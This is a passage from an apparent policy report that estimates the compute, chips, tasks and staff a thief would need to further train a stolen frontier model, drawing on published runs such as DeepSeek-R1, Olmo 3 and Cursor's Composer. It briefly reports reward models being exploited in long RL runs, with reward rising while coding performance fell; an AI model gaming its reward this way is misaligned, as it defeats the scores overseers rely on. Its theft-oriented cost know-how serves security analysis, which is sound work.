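The broad phase is a good test of the rule of thumb because it is close to a trillion tokens. The 6N rule at 30% utilisation gives about 18,000 GPU-hours. The team used 40% more, because utilisation was 25% and the work per token was about 15% above the rule. If a run on the worked model exceeded its estimate by the same proportion, a trillion tokens would take 250,000 H100-hours, which matches the figure from the EngGPT2 utilisation. At 131,072 tokens per sequence, the work per token was double what the rule gives, so 100 billion tokens of long documents took as many hours as 195 billion tokens of ordinary length.

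Supervised fine-tuning took a third of the total. The team used three successive datasets of 12 to 15 million rows each. The run that produced the final fine-tuned checkpoint processed about 80 billion tokens, but the model learned directly from only about 15 billion of them. The rest were mainly users' messages, tool outputs and other context, which take as much compute to process as the answers do.

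Even a thief who stole the final checkpoint might face a similar cost, because training it on a trillion tokens of new text would probably undo much of its post-training.

Raj and colleagues count only the runs that led to the released model. They exclude tests, retries, discarded runs, comparisons of data mixtures, experimental versions, and the compute for translating training examples. One excluded comparison trained on 120 billion tokens. At the broad phase's rate, that would have taken about 3,100 GPU-hours, four times as many as the released RL run. The team also had to discard one continuation of the fine-tuning and rebuild the dataset because of a data-splitting error.

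An early mistake wasted little compute but badly damaged the model. The team meant to keep the old weights fixed while fitting the new vocabulary. But weight decay, a standard optimizer feature that shrinks weights slightly at every step, still acted on the old vocabulary entries even though their gradients were zero. These entries changed by about 4%, and the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning in English, fell from 79% to 34%, not far above chance. The team found the cause and repeated the stage.

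### What the training bought

The gain was modest despite this effort. The released model scored 5.2 points higher than its starting checkpoint on a combined measure of Indian-language ability and 1.7 points lower on a similar measure of English. Larger open models still scored higher on both.

Continued pretraining had done better than that suggests. It raised the score on MILU, a test of knowledge in Indian languages, from 41% to 53%, with nearly all of the gain coming in the broad phase. It also lowered English scores, from 78.5% to 75.3% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and from 65% to 55% on the harder MMLU-Pro. The later RL stage raised scores in mathematics and science, but its rewards did not require the model to answer in the language of the question. On one set of Indian-language reading questions, the share of answers in English rose from 9% to 92%. An unreleased version, whose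 RL included a reward for using the right language, gained 14.6 points on the Indian-language measure and lost 5.4 in English.

The gains were also largest where the parent model was weakest. In the 120-billion-token comparison, the MILU score for Kannada rose by 14 points, while the score for Hindi, the strongest of the eight languages at the start, fell by about 2. A stolen frontier model has already seen most of the text that a thief could easily collect, so another trillion tokens of ordinary web pages might add very little. A thief would more plausibly use continued pretraining to strengthen the model in one field, with data that the original developer lacked or neglected, much as the coding company Cursor continued the pretraining of another company's model on code.

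### Smaller runs, and the share that goes to reinforcement learning

Continued pretraining can also be smaller than this. *Sunflower* (2025) describes models for the languages of Uganda, the largest of which started from Qwen 3 32B. Continued pretraining of that model took about eight hours on eight H200s, or 64 GPU-hours. At 30% utilisation, that is enough to train on roughly 350 million tokens. A single server was sufficient because a model of this size needs only about half a terabyte of memory at the standard 16 bytes per parameter.

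*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) covers two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, of which 3 billion are active. Continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) took 327 GPU-hours in all. The main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, and failed attempts raised that by 46% to 2,472.

In this project, RL used five times as much compute as all the other training combined. For the search agent in *Glasseek*, it used more than six times as much as fine-tuning (1,536 GPU-hours against 240). At Gnani.AI, RL took 763 GPU-hours, or 1.4% of the total. Much of the difference is due to Gnani.AI training its model on more than a trillion tokens before RL began, but its RL run was also small, and the released checkpoint comes from step 40.

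## What does a reinforcement-learning run cost?

Unlike supervised training, RL requires the model to generate its own training examples by attempting tasks, which usually takes more chip time than learning from them. RL takes about 8N FLOP per generated token, a third more than the 6N of ordinary training, but the difference in chip-hours is much larger. In two well-documented runs on models with about as many active parameters as the worked model, a billion tokens took roughly 1,900 to 5,200 chip-hours, whereas a billion tokens of pretraining would take about 180.

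### One step of the loop

The Chinese developer DeepSeek gives an unusually full description of its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from the base checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and applied RL with no fine-tuning beforehand. The result was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step went as follows:

1. The software drew 32 questions from a dataset of problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic.
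2. The model wrote 16 different answers to each question, or 512 rollouts in all. Each could run to 32,768 tokens, and to 65,536 late in training.
3. A program scored the rollouts, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running code against test cases.
4. The training software compared each rollout's score with the others for the same question, and adjusted the weights to make the better ones more likely.
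5. The machines that generate text received the new weights.

The comparison in the fourth step is simple. If a rollout has reward r, its advantage is

- A = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it in the wrong ones. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even though generating them took the same compute.

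DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and used them for 16 updates in a row, so it needed the fifth step only once every 16 updates. For the worked model, that step means sending 2.1 terabytes of weights to every copy that generates text, or about 2.5 gigabytes if the thief trains only the rank-16 adapter described earlier.

### The 8N rule

Generating a token takes one forward pass, or 2N FLOP. Training on it takes the usual 6N. That gives:

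- RL: FLOP ≈ 8 × N × D, where D is the number of tokens generated

For the worked model this is about 2.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 2.6 × 10²⁰ per billion tokens.

Many recipes add further passes. DeepSeek added 2N by running each rollout through a reference model, an older copy of the weights used to keep the new ones from drifting too far. Scoring rollouts with a second model of the same size adds another 2N. An older algorithm, PPO, also trains a value model to predict the reward. This model is usually about as large as the main one, so training it can nearly double the total. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, uses the group average instead of a value model. Some recipes discard rollouts the model can't learn from, and each discarded token takes only the 2N used to generate it.

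Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, written just after the model's release in January 2025, also arrives at 8 FLOP per parameter, but by a different route. It counts 4N for generation, because DeepSeek-V3 has an unusually compute-hungry attention mechanism, and 4N for the backward pass, on the assumption that training can reuse the forward pass from generation. In practice the training software usually repeats the forward pass, so the true figure for this model was probably nearer 10N. With 2 trillion generated tokens, the 8N rule gives

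- 8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

which matches Epoch AI's published estimate of 6.1 × 10²³. The arithmetic is sound, but the 2 trillion tokens turned out to be far too many.

### Why generation ties up so many chips

A model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to read all the active weights from memory, which takes much longer than doing the arithmetic with them. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. At two bytes per parameter, the worked model's 32 billion active parameters fill 64 gigabytes, which the chip reads in about 19 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. A system writing a single answer would therefore use about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity, and dividing the weights among more chips would not change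 that proportion.

The remedy is to generate many answers at once, so that each time the chip reads a weight, it can use it for all of them. An ordinary model would need about 300 simultaneous answers before arithmetic became the limit. The worked model would need about 14,000, because each token uses only 8 of 384 experts, so each expert is used for one token in 48 on average. The chips may run out of memory well before that, because each answer also needs its own working memory, which grows with its length. Training avoids this problem because the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights.

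Uneven answer lengths waste more time. A batch may contain answers of 1,000 tokens and of 30,000, and most of the capacity sits idle while the longest ones finish. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed generation, scoring, updating and weight transfer in a system where each phase waits for the one before it. Many developers now let the phases overlap. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a system whose generating chips receive new weights in the middle of an answer and continue without stopping. It needed less compute than a more conventional arrangement to reach about the same final performance.

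Even so, generation remains the bottleneck. To train the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of its open model Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI used 20 eight-GPU servers to generate text and 8 to train on it, but the training servers still spent 75% of their time waiting for data (*Olmo 3*, 2025). In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found that the generating chips drew about 600 watts each and the training chips 130 to 220. Generation used 87% of the energy in this last part of the model's training, even though the system already overlapped the two kinds of work.

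Text generation depends on memory speed, so older chips are less far behind at it than their peak speed suggests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* estimates that an H100 generates text about 1.7 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, and that cheaply rented A100s can be better value for generation.

### DeepSeek's published hours

DeepSeek later disclosed how long its training took, in the version of its paper that appeared in *Nature*. All the work ran on 512 H800s, which have the H100's peak speed:

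| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (RL from the base checkpoint) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 (the released model) | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters story, gives R1's total training time as 80 hours, but that covers only the last stage. Training R1-Zero took another 198 hours. The 80-hour figure also leaves out the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, which Epoch AI puts at about 2.7 million H800-hours, though a thief would not have to repeat the pretraining.

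These hours are inconsistent with Epoch AI's FLOP estimate for the R1-Zero stage. To perform 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 101,000 chip-hours, each chip would have needed to sustain 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is well above its 16-bit peak and above even the 8-bit peak that Epoch AI assumed.

The explanation is that Epoch AI overestimated the number of rollouts about a hundredfold. DeepSeek had not yet published the number, so Epoch AI assumed 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers to each, based on the company's earlier work, and named this assumption as its largest source of uncertainty. Over 8,000 steps, that came to 524 million rollouts. DeepSeek actually used 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or 5.3 million in total.

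DeepSeek does not give the average length of an answer. Epoch AI read about 4,000 tokens off an early chart, and the final steps, which had a higher length limit, would have raised the average. If the average was between 4,000 and 10,000 tokens, the run generated 21 to 53 billion tokens. Under the 8N rule, that takes 0.6 to 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, between a hundredth and a fortieth of the original estimate.

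On these figures, utilisation was only 2 to 4%. The run's timing supports this estimate, though it seems implausibly low for a company known for efficient engineering. The run had 650 rounds of generation in 198 hours, so a round and its 16 updates took 18 minutes on average. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served the model to customers, one answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes. The GPUs probably spent much of each round waiting for the longest answers to finish.

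Epoch AI's cost estimate was much closer than its FLOP estimate because Epoch AI assumed both far too many tokens and far too high a utilisation, and the two errors partly cancelled. It estimated that the first RL phase cost about $1 million, five times the $202,000 that DeepSeek reported. A FLOP count alone can therefore be a very poor guide to how many chips an RL run occupies and for how long.

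### Other published runs

The Olmo 3 run is consistent with this. Morrison and colleagues report 96,561 H100-hours for the last part of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's training, nearly all of it RL, and about 18.7 billion tokens processed by the training chips. Under the 8N rule, processing those tokens took 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 1.4%. The true utilisation is probably somewhat higher, because the hours include a short stage of preference optimisation and the tokens exclude any rollouts the team discarded.

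Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which has 14 billion parameters, had one of the smaller RL runs. In its 2025 analysis of reasoning models, Epoch AI multiplies 90 steps by 64 problems per step, 8 attempts per problem and roughly 10,000 tokens per attempt to get 460 million tokens, which took under 10²⁰ FLOP. The run could be this small because the model had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples from OpenAI's o3-mini. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra was likewise trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers before its 140,000 H100-hours of RL. At DeepSeek's 2 to 4% utilisation, those hours would amount to 1 to 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a tenth of the Epoch AI estimate given earlier.

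Some runs disclosed in 2026 fall in between. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of RL for coding, trained a 32-billion-parameter model six times with different settings. Each run took about 44 hours on 256 H100s, and the six runs together used 67,584 GPU-hours.

| RL run | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 0.46 billion | under 10²⁰ | not published |
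| Gnani.AI, released run | 3.3 billion | not published | – | 763 (H200) |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, one 32B reasoning run | 32 billion | not published | – | 11,264 (H100) |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 32 billion | 18.7 billion | 5 × 10²¹ | 96,561 (H100) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 37 billion | 21–53 billion | 0.6–1.6 × 10²² | 101,000 (H800) |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 253 billion | not published | 10²² to 10²³ | 140,000 (H100) |

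For the worked model, the 8N rule and the 5 to 20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for RL give 360 to 1,400 H100-hours per billion tokens. DeepSeek's run took between 1,900 and 4,800, depending on the average length of its answers, and Olmo's took 5,200. At the rates of those two runs, 20 billion tokens of RL on the worked model might take 38,000 to 103,000 H100-hours. That is 6 to 17 days on 256 chips, and it costs $150,000 to $615,000 at October 2026 list prices. Such a run needs less than 3% of the FLOP of continued pretraining on a trillion tokens, but between a fifth and three-fifths of the chip-hours. Both runs date from 2025, and better software may have reduced the chip-hours since.

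*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to what a thief would attempt. A team at Thomson Reuters, working with Imperial College London, started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open model that had already been through post-training, and updated all its weights in several stages that included RL. The final run took three weeks and cost under $450,000 in GPU time, and the team never had more than 368 B200s. The model's average score on the team's own set of benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5. Its score on a test of legal agents rose from 70.6 to 85.7, while its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Further training can therefore improve a model that has already been post-trained, at least in the fields its new owner cares about.

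Including staff, experts, data and experiments, the whole project cost about $40 million, some 90 times as much as the final run. Experiments are an especially large part of the cost in RL. Morrison and colleagues found that 91 to 93% of the GPU-hours in Olmo 3's RL went to development, such as testing reward designs and settings. A thief who had to repeat that work, instead of following a published recipe, would need 11 to 14 times as many GPU-hours as the final runs alone.

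### What more RL compute buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out how performance grows with RL compute. They used Nvidia's GB200s, which have about 2.5 times the H100's peak speed, and mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Every 100 steps they measured its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 problems held back from the same dataset. The results followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

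- R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the compute used, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model reaches 75% of that gain at three times C_mid and 90% at nine times. If B is 2, it reaches 90% at three times C_mid.

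The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and extended it to 100,000, and the measured results stayed close to it. The same was true for a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, when they fitted the curve to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run suggest an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling. The method works only for stable recipes, and the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress is irregular.

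Different recipes had different ceilings, and some that looked better early on ended up worse. One of the largest effects came from computing the model's final layer at higher precision, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. No amount of extra compute would have closed that gap at the original precision. Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model also raised the ceiling. The larger model, Scout, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

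The gains a thief can get from a given set of tasks and a given method have a ceiling. The original developer has probably already taken the stolen model far up the curve on common kinds of task, so more of the same training would add little. Substantial gains would require new tasks or a better method. A thief can find out whether a large run is worthwhile by doing a small one first and fitting the curve to its results.

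The curve describes success on new problems of the same kind as those in training. Khatri and colleagues saw similar improvement on a separate mathematics competition, and a joint run on mathematics and coding followed the same pattern in both subjects. They do not establish how far these gains carry over to other kinds of tasks.

### Dividing a budget between problems and attempts

A developer can spend the same number of rollouts in different ways: more attempts at each problem, more problems in each batch, or more updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 H200-hours to compare them, on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They write the budget as

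- C = problems per batch × attempts per problem × number of updates

The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. On problems the model could already solve 30 to 60% of the time, it levelled off at around 512, and 2,048 attempts did no better. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per problem. On hard problems the best number was lower, because many of the extra attempts went to problems the model never solved and so could not learn from.

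On the easier problems, more attempts mainly made the model more consistent at what it could already do, while on the hard ones they helped it find a first correct solution to more problems.

The number of problems per batch mattered less than the number of attempts per problem. On the easier set, varying the number of problems changed the final score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for the number of attempts. Khatri and colleagues had found that dividing a fixed batch differently between problems and attempts made almost no difference, but they tested a much narrower range of 8 to 32 attempts per problem.

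If the pattern holds for larger models, a bigger RL budget should be spent mostly on more parallel rollouts per update rather than on more updates. Copies of the model can generate rollouts independently, whereas each update has to wait for the last one, so a thief with more chips could run a larger job without taking proportionally longer.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the size of the problem set limits how much compute is useful. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to 512 attempts per problem. With 500 problems, 256 attempts worked best, and 512 made the model overfit, so it did better on the training problems but worse on new ones. Training only on hard problems made the model worse at easier ones, though mixing in some easier problems largely prevented this.

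### Tasks, environments and scoring

RL needs tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and a reliable way to tell whether it succeeded. DeepSeek's dataset from early 2025 contained 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 coding problems, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. Most came with a known answer or a set of tests. The company left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them.

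Such a collection would be of little use to someone who had stolen a frontier model. The model would solve most of the problems every time, and it would learn nothing from a group of 16 correct answers. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any problem once their model solved it at least 90% of the time. A better stolen model would have fewer public problems left after that filter, and new ones would be harder to write and check. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that the supply of suitable problems might limit the growth of reasoning training.

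Developers now buy many of their training tasks. The SemiAnalysis report *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counts more than 35 companies that sell training environments. A working copy of a website, where an agent can practise ordering food or booking a car, often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. That comes to several million dollars, many times the cost of the 20-billion-token run above, although a developer can reuse an environment for later models. Doctors, lawyers and financial specialists write other tasks and the rubrics for grading the answers.

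Coding tasks are easier to collect in bulk, because software projects keep a public record of bugs and fixes. The SWE-rebench project started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and ended up with 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than 5% of the total. It kept a change only if at least one test failed before the fix, all the failing tests passed afterwards, and the change met several other conditions. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its later model V3.2. The SWE-smith project creates more tasks by putting bugs into working code and checking that they break a test.

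Language models do much of this work. In SWE-rebench, a model reads each project's files and writes the instructions for installing it. DeepSeek had one of its earlier models write programs that generate test cases, then kept the tests that accepted known correct solutions and caught known faulty ones. A thief would have a frontier model to do the same, so the shortage of tasks is probably less of an obstacle than it would seem from the prices, particularly in coding. Some environments are also free. Most vendors sell under exclusive contracts, but the company Prime Intellect publishes its own environments and runs a hub where others can share theirs. A thief backed by a state with its own AI industry might already have a large collection of environments. Kourabi and Patel believe at least one American supplier of training data sells to Chinese developers, including Moonshot.

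Reliable scoring is harder to automate, because RL trains the model to do whatever scores well, including exploiting the scorer's mistakes. DeepSeek used only rules to score R1-Zero, since it had found that models acting as judges were easy to exploit in long runs. For the released R1, it also wanted helpful answers to open-ended questions, which no rule can grade, so it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When DeepSeek used that reward model in training for too long, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. It therefore used such rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage.

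## What did it take Cursor to extend another company's model?

The closest public parallel to extending a stolen model is Composer, a family of coding models from Cursor, an American company whose software lets AI agents write and edit programs. Cursor built Composer 2 (March 2026) and Composer 2.5 (May 2026) by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor had permission. Moonshot had released the weights openly, and in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, it described Cursor's access as part of an "authorized commercial partnership". Cursor's figures need no rescaling because Kimi K2.5 is also this report's worked example. They suggest that Cursor used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on Kimi K2.5.

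### What Moonshot had already spent

Neither company has published a FLOP count, so the absolute figures here are estimates. They start from the token counts in *Kimi K2* and *Kimi K2.5* and apply the 6N rule with 32 billion active parameters:

| Stage | Tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 pretraining | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5, further pretraining on text and images | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
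| Kimi K2.5, training on longer documents | 0.7 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Total | 31.2 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |

At 30% utilisation, that is about 5.5 million H100-hours. The figure in the first row is slightly too high, because Moonshot continued from a checkpoint saved shortly before the end of Kimi K2's pretraining. The figure in the third row is too low, because long documents take more compute per token than the rule accounts for. The table also leaves out post-training, whose compute Moonshot has not disclosed.

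### What Cursor added

Soon after Composer 2 came out, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute behind it came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). For the next version, the company gave the figure itself. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts the share of additional training and RL at 85%, which leaves 15% for the base. Dividing Moonshot's estimated total by these shares gives:

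- Composer 2: 6.0 × 10²⁴ ÷ 0.25 = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in all, 1.8 × 10²⁵ of it Cursor's
- Composer 2.5: 6.0 × 10²⁴ ÷ 0.15 = 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in all, 3.4 × 10²⁵ of it Cursor's

At 30% utilisation, Cursor's part of the training comes to about 17 million H100-hours for Composer 2 and 31 million for Composer 2.5. At October 2026 list prices, that would cost $67 million to $100 million for Composer 2 and $126 million to $188 million for Composer 2.5. Cursor probably paid much less, since large customers rarely pay list prices and it used newer chips.

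These estimates could easily be off by a factor of two. "About a quarter" might mean 20 to 30%, which would put Cursor's part of Composer 2 between 1.4 and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Cursor counted only the training that turned Kimi K2 into K2.5, and not Kimi K2's pretraining, these estimates would all halve. Cursor also doesn't say whether it measured compute in operations, chip-hours or money. RL tends to use chips inefficiently, so if the shares refer to chip-hours, Cursor performed fewer operations than estimated here.

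The estimate of 17 million H100-hours can be roughly checked against the time Cursor had. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2.5 is dated 2 February 2026, and Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March. If Cursor got the weights at about the time of the report, it had 45 days, and would have needed about 15,000 H100s running continuously. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano said the company had tens of thousands of GPUs. Cursor trained on Nvidia's B300s, mostly in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which makes them several times as fast as H100s running in 16-bit. A few thousand B300s could have done the same work at 30% utilisation, so the estimate is feasible even if utilisation during RL was well below 30%.

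By any of these readings, the project was far larger than the others described so far. Cursor's part of Composer 2 used about 90 times as many FLOP as continued pretraining on a trillion tokens, and more than a thousand times the high estimate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Cursor has not published how that compute was split between continued pretraining and RL, but Cassano described the continued pretraining alone as almost "pre-training scale".

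### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training in detail but doesn't give token counts or chip-hours. The team first compared three open models. Kimi K2.5 scored highest on an internal test of programming knowledge, with 83% against 79% for GLM-5 and 69% for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek's model was better at keeping track of edits to a file and at predicting Cursor's private code. The team chose Kimi partly because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. They ignored scores on agent benchmarks, because RL can change those abilities so much that the earlier scores are a poor guide to the final result.

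Moonshot released only the post-trained checkpoint of Kimi K2.5. Unless the partnership gave Cursor an unreleased checkpoint, Cursor started its continued pretraining from a model that had already been through fine-tuning and RL, as a thief who had only the final checkpoint would have to. If continued pretraining undid any of Moonshot's post-training, that would have mattered little to Cursor, which planned to do its own.

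Cursor continued pretraining the model on a mixture of mostly code. It used most of the compute on sequences of about 32,000 tokens, followed by a shorter phase at 256,000 tokens and a brief round of supervised fine-tuning. To test whether continued pretraining helped, the team trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of it, then put each through the same RL run. The versions that predicted code better before RL earned higher rewards after it, so continued pretraining was partly a way for Cursor to improve the results of RL.

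The RL stage followed the loop described in the previous section, with tasks that imitated real sessions in Cursor's product. It updated all the weights and never used the same task twice. Some attempts were too long for the model's context window, so the model learned to summarise its work and carry on from the summary. Cassano said this lets an attempt run to millions of tokens.

### A system spread over several regions

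Cursor's RL system had separate services for training, generation, environments and evaluation. It used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. The weight updates, which require chips to exchange data constantly, all took place in one cluster. The company Fireworks AI ran generation on clusters in the United States and Europe. Cassano counted four clusters in total, and said Cursor also used GPUs that served its previous model, Composer 1.5, at times of day when few customers were using that model.

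Cursor worked this way because a single large cluster was hard to find. In the same interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks said a cluster twice the size would have been significantly harder to find. Generation can run on smaller groups of chips, including older or mixed types, because separate copies of the model don't need to communicate.

The clusters do need the latest weights, and a training step took between 5 and 15 minutes. Dzhulgakov put a full copy of the model at about one terabyte, but one RL step changes the weights very little. Cursor therefore sent only the compressed differences, which *Composer 2 Technical Report* puts at "a handful of gigabytes". Five gigabytes every ten minutes is about 70 megabits per second, which an ordinary office internet connection can handle. Dzhulgakov's figure was higher, at perhaps a twentieth of the full model, or 50 gigabytes. Either way,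 the clusters needed no direct link to one another. Each fetched the updates from commercial cloud storage, which matters for detection, as a later section discusses.

Cassano also disputed the common view that RL needs more chips for generation than for training. He argued that with perfectly efficient software, generation would need only a third as many chips as training, the ratio of 2N to 6N. He blamed the usual ratio on poorly optimised open-source software. Dzhulgakov gave the conventional split as one-third of the chips for training and two-thirds for generation, close to what the Olmo 3 team used. Cursor has not published its actual ratio, and Fireworks sells generation software, so Cassano's figure is best read as a theoretical limit.

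Each environment was a virtual machine that ran on ordinary processors and had a full set of programming tools and a web browser. One of Cursor's environment clusters can manage hundreds of thousands of these machines and start more than 500 a second. Cassano said the training software might request 100,000 at once, which would take one cluster a little over three minutes at that rate. Cursor also ran a second copy of its product's servers so that tools such as code search behaved in training as they do for customers.

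Much of the difficulty was in details that a weight file doesn't contain. For instance, tiny rounding differences can make the training software pick different experts for a token than the generation software did. Training then adjusts parts of the model that played no role in producing the answer. Cursor addressed this by recording which experts were chosen during generation and reusing those choices in training. In another case, a faster but less exact way of dividing in 4-bit arithmetic made training break down after about a hundred steps.

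### What the compute bought

Cursor tested Kimi K2.5 in its own software alongside the Composer models. Moonshot had already published its own results for two of the three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, tested by Moonshot | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 | – |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

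Composer 2's largest gain over Kimi K2.5, 25 points, was on CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's own engineers. CursorBench also favours Composer 2 the most, because Composer 2 was trained with exactly the tools used in this test and Kimi was not. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bugs to fix in several programming languages, unfamiliar software seems to have lowered Kimi's score by about eight points, and Composer 2 beat Moonshot's own score for Kimi by less than a point. The gain on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, is more convincing, at 11 to 14 points depending on whose score for Kimi one uses.

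For Composer 2.5, Cursor started again from the same Kimi checkpoint and, by the estimates above, used nearly twice as much of its own compute as it had for Composer 2. The new model gained another 6 to 8 points on the two public benchmarks. On a newer and harder version of CursorBench, it scored 63.2%, compared with 52.2% for Composer 2. Cursor also changed its training methods and tasks, so the extra compute can't explain all of the improvement.

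Independent tests broadly support these results. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports scores from an index of coding agents by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Composer 2.5 scored 63, against 65 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 67 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, each in its maker's own software and at a high reasoning setting. Both rivals did worse than Composer when they ran in Cursor's software.

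This is a much larger gain than OpenAI's researchers got from training gpt-oss on hacking, but Cursor probably used far more compute, had far more tasks, and added continued pretraining. Its RL also seems to have done more than make the model more consistent, because the average score and the best score from several attempts at each task both rose during training. If RL had only made the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, the best score should have stayed roughly flat.

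But Cursor's model is specialized for software engineering. Cassano compared a model's weights to a storage drive with limited space, and said the company wanted to use all of it for software engineering inside Cursor. Cursor has published no results in medicine, law or languages, where the model may have become worse, as Thomson Reuters' legal model did at coding. Cursor's results therefore don't show that the same compute would have made Kimi K2.5 better in general. They also don't show that all of the compute was necessary, since Cursor reports no version of the full run that used less.

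Cassano said Cursor started from an existing model instead of pretraining its own because this got a useful product to customers much sooner. By the time Composer 2.5 came out, Cursor was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, using what Cursor said was ten times as much total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, that would be about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), which gave Cursor access to far more chips.

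### How a thief's position would differ

A thief would have to manage without Cursor's suppliers. Fireworks ran the generation and lent Cursor Dzhulgakov, who spent much of several months there working on the infrastructure. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush also thanks Colfax, a company that helped write some of the low-level GPU code. The research team has 54 listed members. A state with its own AI industry could assemble a comparable group, but a criminal gang probably couldn't. A thief with weaker generation software would also need more chips. With the same training cluster, the conventional split Dzhulgakov described needs 2.25 times as many chips in total as Cassano's ideal.

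Kimi K2.5 was also a public model that outside companies already knew how to run. Someone who stole a closed model would have to write or adapt the software to run it, and couldn't ask for help.

Anyone who sold access to a model built on stolen weights would risk exposure, however well they had hidden the training. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, but users found references to it and pressed the company for an explanation. Moonshot issued a public statement the day after the launch. Keeping the model private would avoid this risk, but the thief would then have no users to learn from. Cursor uses its users' requests to decide what its training tasks should look like. It also trains directly on their reactions, releasing an updated model every few hours.

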